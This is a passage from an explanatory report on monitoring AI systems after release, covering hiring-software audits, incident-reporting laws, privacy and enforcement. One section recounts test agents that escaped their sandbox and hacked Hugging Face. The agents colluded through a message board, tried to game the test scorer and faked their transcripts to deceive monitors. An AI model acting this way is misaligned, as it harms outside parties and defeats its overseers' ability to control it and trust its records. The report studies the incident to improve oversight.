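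For most hiring software, a regulator could start with these cheaper checks and require cryptographic proofs only from vendors whose results don't match. Proofs are more useful from the start when the service is hard to test secretly, or when it would be too late to learn from the harm after it happened, as with a model that might help someone build a weapon. Even with proofs, the checker would have to make the test hard to recognise.

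## Monitoring impacts after release

Even an honest pre-release test is done before most people have used the system. Users then change their behaviour. For example, once applicants learn that software scores their interviews, some will read out answers written by a chatbot, and the score may no longer separate good candidates from weak ones. Employers also start using the software for new purposes and in new conditions, such as when a company moves its interviews from a quiet office to people's phones.

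Testing an AI system at one employer can miss some harms. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same software with the same settings, and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 2. A checker at any one employer would find the same 50 per cent rejection rate in both cases. Other harms may take years to appear, such as doctors getting worse at reading scans because software does it for them. Diakopoulos points out that auditing is poorly suited to effects that become visible only over a long period.

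### From event to public knowledge

Before the public learns of a harmful event, somebody has to log it, notice it, recognise what kind of event it is, report it, investigate it and publish the result, and some events are lost at every step.

A useful log for interview software would contain the date, the software's version and settings, the recording, the transcript, the score, and whether a recruiter overruled the score. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and companies must normally keep them for at least six months. If an applicant complains after that, the logs may already have been deleted.

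A garbled job interview is much harder to detect than a car crash. The software still produces a score, the recruiter sees a low number, and the applicant gets a polite rejection. If she complains, the vendor's support desk might file her complaint under "microphone problems" with 40 others from deaf applicants, and nobody would compare them.

The company may then have no duty to tell anyone outside, or may interpret its duty narrowly. A regulator that does get a report needs staff and access to investigate it. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and request access to the most capable models, but the unit that uses these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. A regulator may also keep its findings confidential.

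### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers both published reports on 26 August, so readers can see where the warnings got lost.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own servers.

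ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the machines or processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

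OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic had knocked out Artifactory, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages.

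Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Classification seems to have been the weakest step, because staff detected the message board but saw it as no reason to stop the test. OpenAI itself says that its incident response leaders did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI did not notice the attack. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. A day later OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alert about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role about a week after the breach, as Fortune's *OpenAI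 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and it told the public on 21 July. Making the connection might have taken much longer if the victim had had weaker monitoring.

### Six days and seven questions

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They had planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six.

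The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the last one. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or how well the company investigated and fixed it. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May.

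The researchers could not query the main model, an unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

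Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their evidence was. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in the period. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the collection covered slightly more than 90 per cent of that activity.

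The agents had falsified some of these records. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that the researchers found were all small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Developers should therefore keep logs where the system being monitored cannot change them.

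Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the breach, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. They saw no evidence that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the data.

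The investigation still led to a different explanation of the models' behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's explanation from July, that the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

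The researchers also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting it, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a good reason to also have investigators who don't need a company's invitation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who thinks that what OpenAI knew and when is still an open question. OpenAI partly answered that question in its own report by disclosing the earlier alerts. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

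### Who has to report what

OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. The main legal duties to report incidents are as follows.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
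| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

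California's terms come from the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's definition is nearly the same. Two of them (stealing or tampering with a model's weights, and losing control of a model) count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens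 outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the breach at Hugging Face, and Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislature hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether that exclusion applies is open to argument, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception, yet the agents faked parts of their transcripts. Even if it does not apply, the state would have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the fakes that the researchers found were trials aimed at a test scorer. The official reading is defensible, so the reporting trigger is too narrow to cover an event that many people regard as a serious warning.

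The RAISE Act's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its trigger is the same. Its 72-hour period does start earlier, when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but a company could still dispute when it "learned" them. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the message board in June, but the leaders responsible did not.

Aviation monitoring is broader and includes near misses, because the same mistake may kill people the next time. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. Driverless-car companies have to report crashes in which an airbag goes off, even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI developers might cover any case in which an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission. After the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes,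 none of which triggered SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for a stronger law.

The EU requires providers to report a wider range of incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers breaches of anti-discrimination law, for example, so it could apply to interview software that unlawfully disadvantages deaf applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* explains that the provider must notify the authorities. But because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, this duty will probably have little effect on hiring software before December 2027. The provider also has to recognise that its software caused the harm, which is difficult if employers hold the records.

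Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has filed a report under Article 55 about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. The European Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

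Companies will report incidents more readily if confidentiality keeps the reports from going straight to their competitors or to people suing them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's template for these reports also makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if a regulator publishes only anonymised totals, customers can't find out whether their own supplier had an incident. Once a company has fixed the flaw, the regulator could publish the company's name, the type of event and the remedy, and still withhold technical details.

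California also lets members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Volunteers and researchers keep public databases of AI incidents that don't depend on companies' reports. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Its editors group reports about the same event and link to the sources, which are mostly news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects news reports automatically. The European Commission (2025) wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework as far as possible, which would make it easier to combine the two sets of data.

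These databases are good for learning what can go wrong. A vendor of interview software can look up how similar products have failed and test for the same faults. They can't show how often a system fails, because the number of entries depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that get recorded

Suppose people use a kind of software 10 million times in one year, with 20 incidents per million uses, and 5 per cent of the incidents reach a database. That makes 200 incidents and 10 entries. The next year, people use it 30 million times, the rate falls to 10 incidents per million uses, and 10 per cent of incidents reach the database because journalists have become more interested. That makes 300 incidents and 30 entries. The number of entries has tripled even though the software has become twice as safe per use.

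Comparisons between companies have the same problem. A well-known company attracts more coverage than an obscure one, and a company that discloses its failures gets more entries than one that hides them. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed escapes from a test environment. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, which showed that a developer's silence was little evidence that it had had no escapes.

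### Evidence that outsiders collect themselves

Researchers can also observe a system in use without waiting for a company to report anything. They can, for example, set up test accounts that follow a script. If two accounts differ only in the user's stated age, any lasting difference in what they are shown probably comes from the age. But scripted accounts don't behave like real users, and the company may recognise them.

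Outsiders can also ask real users to donate their data, often through a browser extension that records what a website shows them. Diakopoulos considers this stronger evidence than data from simulated users because it captures what people really experience, but volunteers may differ from other users.

In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla combined donated data with an experiment to test whether YouTube stops recommending a kind of video when people ask it to. Volunteers installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or, for a control group, no signal. The researchers assigned volunteers to these groups at random and collected about 568 million recommendations from 22,722 volunteers. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and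 the researchers used those judgements to train a model that assessed the remaining pairs.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations, compared with no signal |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

For every 100 videos the control group saw that were similar to one they had rejected, people who sent a "dislike" saw 88. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics, which is a fair point about what counts as an unwanted video. But the objection doesn't explain the difference between the signals, because the researchers judged similarity the same way for all of them.

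Donated data show only what reaches the user's screen. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as effects on elections or on children's health. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers can get publicly visible data through a simpler process, though in December 2025 the European Commission found that X, formerly Twitter, had obstructed such access.

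This right could help researchers study how recommendation software affects millions of people, but it doesn't help them study an interview software vendor that has no such platform, no matter how many employers use its product.

### Telling an impact from a coincidence

An AI system does not necessarily cause the harms that follow its use. Suppose a million people ask a health chatbot for advice in one week, and 2 in 1,000 people like them have a heart attack each year. About 38 of the users would then have a heart attack that week even if the chatbot had no effect (1,000,000 × 0.002 / 52). Ten news stories about such users would therefore not show that the chatbot is dangerous, but they would be a good reason to read the conversations, since bad advice in one of them could still have caused a death.

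To estimate an impact, an investigator needs a baseline from before the system arrived, a comparison group that didn't use it, and a count of the people exposed. Take a group of employers that start using interview software, and a similar group that don't. In each group, 2,000 deaf applicants apply in the year before the change and 2,000 in the year after. These are the shares who get a second interview:

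| Employers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the software | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| Did not adopt it | 30% | 28% | −2 points |

The second row suggests that two of the six points would have been lost anyway, perhaps because there were fewer jobs. The other four points are the software's estimated effect. Among the 2,000 applicants exposed, that is 80 people who missed a second interview.

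Each of the four shares is subject to chance, so the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72)/2,000) ≈ 0.039

The effect is therefore about 0.1 to 7.9 points, or 1 to 160 people. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that the two groups of employers would have changed in the same way without the software. An investigator can test this by looking at earlier years. If the employers that adopted it were already interviewing fewer deaf applicants each year, the software may not be to blame. The investigator should also repeat the calculation for hearing applicants. If they lost four points as well, the software may be stricter with everyone. If they lost none, and the deaf applicants' transcripts contain many more errors, the case against the software is strong.

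### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring requires records about people, some of them very personal. A log of interviews contains faces and voices, and a log of chatbot conversations may reveal medical or marital problems. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated the privacy of its users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. The order to keep new conversations ended that September.

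Donated data can expose people who never agreed to take part, such as a volunteer's friends. In 2021, Facebook cited privacy when it closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. The researchers replied that the extension did not collect private information. Companies have an interest in citing privacy against research that might embarrass them, so an independent body should decide such disputes.

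Companies can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by keeping full recordings for a few months, then deleting everything except the system version, score and outcome unless someone has complained. Researchers can work on sensitive data in a secure room and take away only totals. Monitoring for unfairness is harder, because an employer can't compare deaf and hearing applicants without knowing who is deaf, and many applicants would rather not say.

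Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, offers a partial solution. Each applicant privately tosses a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully whether she is deaf. On tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about her. If p is the true share of deaf people,

share answering "yes" = p/2 + 1/4

so p is twice the amount by which the "yes" share exceeds 25 per cent. Suppose 30 per cent of 10,000 applicants answer "yes", but only 28 per cent of the 2,000 whom the software selected. About 10 per cent of the applicants are then deaf, but only 6 per cent of those selected. That means that the software selected about 120 of 1,000 deaf applicants (12 per cent) and 1,880 of 9,000 others (21 per cent).

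Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. The 95 per cent interval for the 6 per cent figure runs from about 2 to 10 per cent, whereas direct answers would have narrowed it to between 5 and 7. A large vendor could make up for this by combining several years of applicants, but a small employer couldn't.

Monitoring conflicts much less with users' privacy when a developer is running internal tests. The transcripts from ExploitGym recorded OpenAI's own agents, not customers' conversations. OpenAI had to protect the stolen credentials and some of Hugging Face's data in the transcripts, but users' privacy was no reason to log less or watch the agents less closely.

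## From a finding to a consequence

Suppose a checker shows that a certain version of interview software gets 12 more words per hundred wrong for deaf applicants than for hearing ones. The vendor could correct the software, newspapers could embarrass the vendor, employers could switch to a rival, a regulator could impose a fine, and a rejected applicant could sue or appeal. Each of these parties needs different evidence, so a finding that is good enough for one may be of little use to another.

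### Six routes and the proof they need

| Route | Who has to act | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Developer | Failures that its engineers can reproduce in a version still in use |
| Public pressure | Journalists, campaigners and the public | A named company and a difference that is easy to understand |
| Lost business | Customers and insurers | A comparison with rival products, or the frequency and cost of claims |
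| Order or fine | Regulator | A breach of a specific rule by a specific company |
| Lawsuit | Court | Evidence that the defendant more likely than not broke the law |
| Appeal | Someone with authority to change the decision | An error in one person's case |

Losing customers hurts a vendor, but a hiring tool's customers are employers, who may never notice that it misjudges deaf applicants. Customer pressure works better when the buyer suffers from the failure, as a hospital does when software puts errors in its records. Insurers need to estimate how often an AI system will lead to a claim, and where they can't, they may refuse to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and these clauses affect careful and careless companies alike.

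The advantage of a lawsuit over the other private routes is that a court can order a company to hand over its records. In an American case about disparate impact (a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group), the applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well. The gap in transcription errors would help the applicant show that the practice causes a disparity, but the applicant would also have to show that the gap affected who got the job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves more of them to private lawyers and the states.

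A rejected applicant can appeal without statistics, but she needs to know what went wrong. If she can see the transcript, she can point to the garbled sentence. European data protection law lets people contest certain decisions made solely by software and have a human review them. Connecticut's new AI law, SB5, takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to disclose the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped that provision. Applicants in Connecticut will therefore learn which tool assessed them, but may not learn why they were rejected.

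### Naming companies: the Gender Shades study

The best-known example of public pressure on AI companies is from 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial services that guessed from a photograph whether a face was male or female. They used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had only the access any paying customer would have. All three services were least accurate on women with darker skin.

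In December 2017 they sent their paper to the three companies without naming them in it. In February 2018 they published the results with the names: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe what happened when they repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had left out, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for women with darker skin:

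| Service | Named in the first study | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper. IBM took 66 days. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months and released theirs a day apart, which fits Raji and Buolamwini's view that naming several rivals at once makes each reluctant to be the last to respond.

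The comparison doesn't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. Nobody had run the 2017 test on Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The named companies improved most on the group the study had highlighted, but that group had the most room to improve, since error rates for men with lighter skin were already close to zero. Still, the speed of the new releases makes it likely that the study had an effect.

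It helped that the measure was simple, that outsiders could buy access and repeat the test, and that the companies could reduce the errors by using more varied training data, without having to admit to breaking any law. Better accuracy did not settle whether anyone should use such software. In 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its service.

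### When silence proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to create similar pressure on employers. They must publish their bias audits and notify applicants that they use an automated tool, so that applicants can avoid unfair tools and employers have a reason to choose better ones.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find this information. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and also looked at its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked what the students found and e-mailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

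The figures don't establish that some 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one has to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and has no duty to tell anyone what it decided.

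Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is hiding or has posted somewhere hard to find. It may also have notified applicants by e-mail, which is legal.

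The search reveals little about compliance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them use a tool covered by the law. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of these had published an audit. If 10 per cent of the 267 used a covered tool, about 27 should have published an audit, and roughly half of them did. If 50 per cent used one, about 134 should have, and only about a tenth did.

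Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law may have caused that change, but it is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and do not have to publish an audit.

The published audits looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were withholding bad results, and a companion study by Lara Groves and others supports this. Several auditors told Groves's team that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. But employers do publish some unfavourable figures. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection a year later, more than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though that figure counts audits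 rather than individual ratios.

Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the results. They would also require employers to file their audits in one public place. As a smaller step, the city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it thinks the law does not apply, to explain why. Failing to declare would then be a violation in itself, and a former recruiter could show that a declaration was false.

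### Two complaints in two years

The city cannot tell from a website who is breaking the law, so enforcement depended mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period.

The auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

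Bad routing explains only part of the low number of complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints also got lost, the two recorded would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. A more basic problem is that applicants rarely know that software scored them, and an employer that illegally gives no notice keeps them from finding out.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, none of them proven, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The department had a workbook for such reviews and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help,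 but used neither properly.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first".

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how complaints are routed, track them, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The department cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is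 weak because even widespread non-compliance would produce very little evidence under this law.

Accounts also differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The department's own review of 32 companies suggests the auditors are right, at least about published material.

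### A more aggressive regulator

The department changed considerably in 2026 under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January, the department announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and one company agreed to reinstate as many as 10,000 workers. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) attributes part of the department's approach to monthly reports that the companies must file, which help it spot violations quickly. Employers that use hiring software do not send the department such reports.

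Gibson Dunn's April account of the new priorities covers hidden fees, subscriptions and gig work, but not Local Law 144. By autumn, AI had become a higher priority. Levine set out a strategy based on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

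Law firms sell advice on preparing for enforcement, so they have an interest in making it sound imminent. A penalty against an employer that published nothing would be a better sign of change, because the department would first have had to find out that the employer used a covered tool.

### When breaking the law is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will comply if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from not complying

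Fines under Local Law 144 go up to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasts all year could therefore bring fines of up to $547,500 (365 × $1,500), which Wright and colleagues use as the maximum. The true maximum can be higher, because each failure to notify an applicant is a separate violation.

If an audit costs $25,000, an employer would save money by skipping it when the chance of the full fine is below 25,000/547,500, or 4.6 per cent. The city found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, or about 6 per cent, and those companies had all published audits that the city could read. The chance of catching a company that published nothing was presumably much lower, and a first offender would be unlikely to get the full fine.

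Publishing an audit can also be expensive. Suppose a bad result raises the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point. That adds $50,000 to the expected cost of complying, so the employer would now save money by staying silent unless the chance of the full fine were above 13.7 per cent. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may be advising clients along these lines. They cite a small case, in which a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants settled with the federal government in 2023 for $365,000. A class action like the one Mobley wants to bring against Workday could cost far more.

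The table compares the maximum fines under three laws for a company with annual revenue of 1 billion, in dollars for the New York laws and euros for the EU law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, one violation lasting a year | $547,500 | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.3% |
| EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 3% |

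New York State's RAISE Act applies to companies that develop the most capable models and have revenue above $500 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If it could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, without the precautions it had promised, the early release would be more profitable even if a $1 million fine were guaranteed. The law may still deter such a company through bad publicity, or because a false statement to the state could be used against it in a later lawsuit.

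The EU's fines grow with the size of the company, so they can deter even when the chance of a fine is small. If complying would cost the company in the table €300,000, breaking the rules would save it money only if the chance of the full €30 million fine were below 1 per cent. But authorities must keep fines proportionate and will seldom impose the maximum. For hiring software, they also have nothing to enforce until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

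### False claims as false advertising

Regulators can sometimes act without a law specific to AI. Under American consumer protection law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. A regulator can compare the claim with the evidence the company had, without having to define fairness or show that anyone was injured.

In April 2025 the FTC brought such a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado had advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing if half of the texts are by humans. The model behind the tool had been developed to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it for general-purpose text, on which it did not work.

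Workado settled with the FTC, and the order became final in August 2025. The company may not advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, and must report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. It paid no fine, but breaking the order could cost it up to $53,088 per violation. Texas reached a similar result with Pieces Technologies, whose error rates it had challenged under state law.

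This route works only against claims that are precise enough to be false, so a company that fears the FTC may respond by advertising fewer numbers. Disclosure rules can limit this by requiring companies to publish certain figures. Consumer law also mainly protects people who relied on the advertisement. An employer misled about interview software might have a claim, but a deaf applicant assessed by that software may not, because the applicant never saw the advertisement.

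### Should publishing an audit protect a company?

Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool, and at both it selects Black applicants at 0.72 times the rate of White ones. Only one pays for an audit and publishes the ratio. A lawyer looking for applicants to represent will find that employer, although the other treats its applicants no better.

To avoid this, some employers audit in private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client confidential. Employers may well find and fix more problems if they can look for them without creating evidence against themselves. But the public can't learn from a confidential review, and an employer that decides not to fix a problem can keep that secret too.

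Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for companies that publish audits required by state or local law. The strongest form would be immunity from discrimination claims for any company with a recent audit. That would be a mistake under Local Law 144, where the company picks the auditor, no result counts as a failure, and one published audit used scores from a random-number generator. Companies would have an incentive to buy the least demanding audit that qualified, and applicants would lose their right to sue even if they could learn nothing from the audit.

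A narrower rule would stop claimants from using a published audit in court, even though the published ratio may be the only evidence of bias an applicant can get before a lawsuit starts.

Connecticut chose a weaker protection. Under SB5, as Cunningham and Witt explain, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. A careful employer gets some credit, and the court can look at how good the testing was. But employers can't know in advance how much credit a court will give, so the protection may not persuade a nervous employer to publish.

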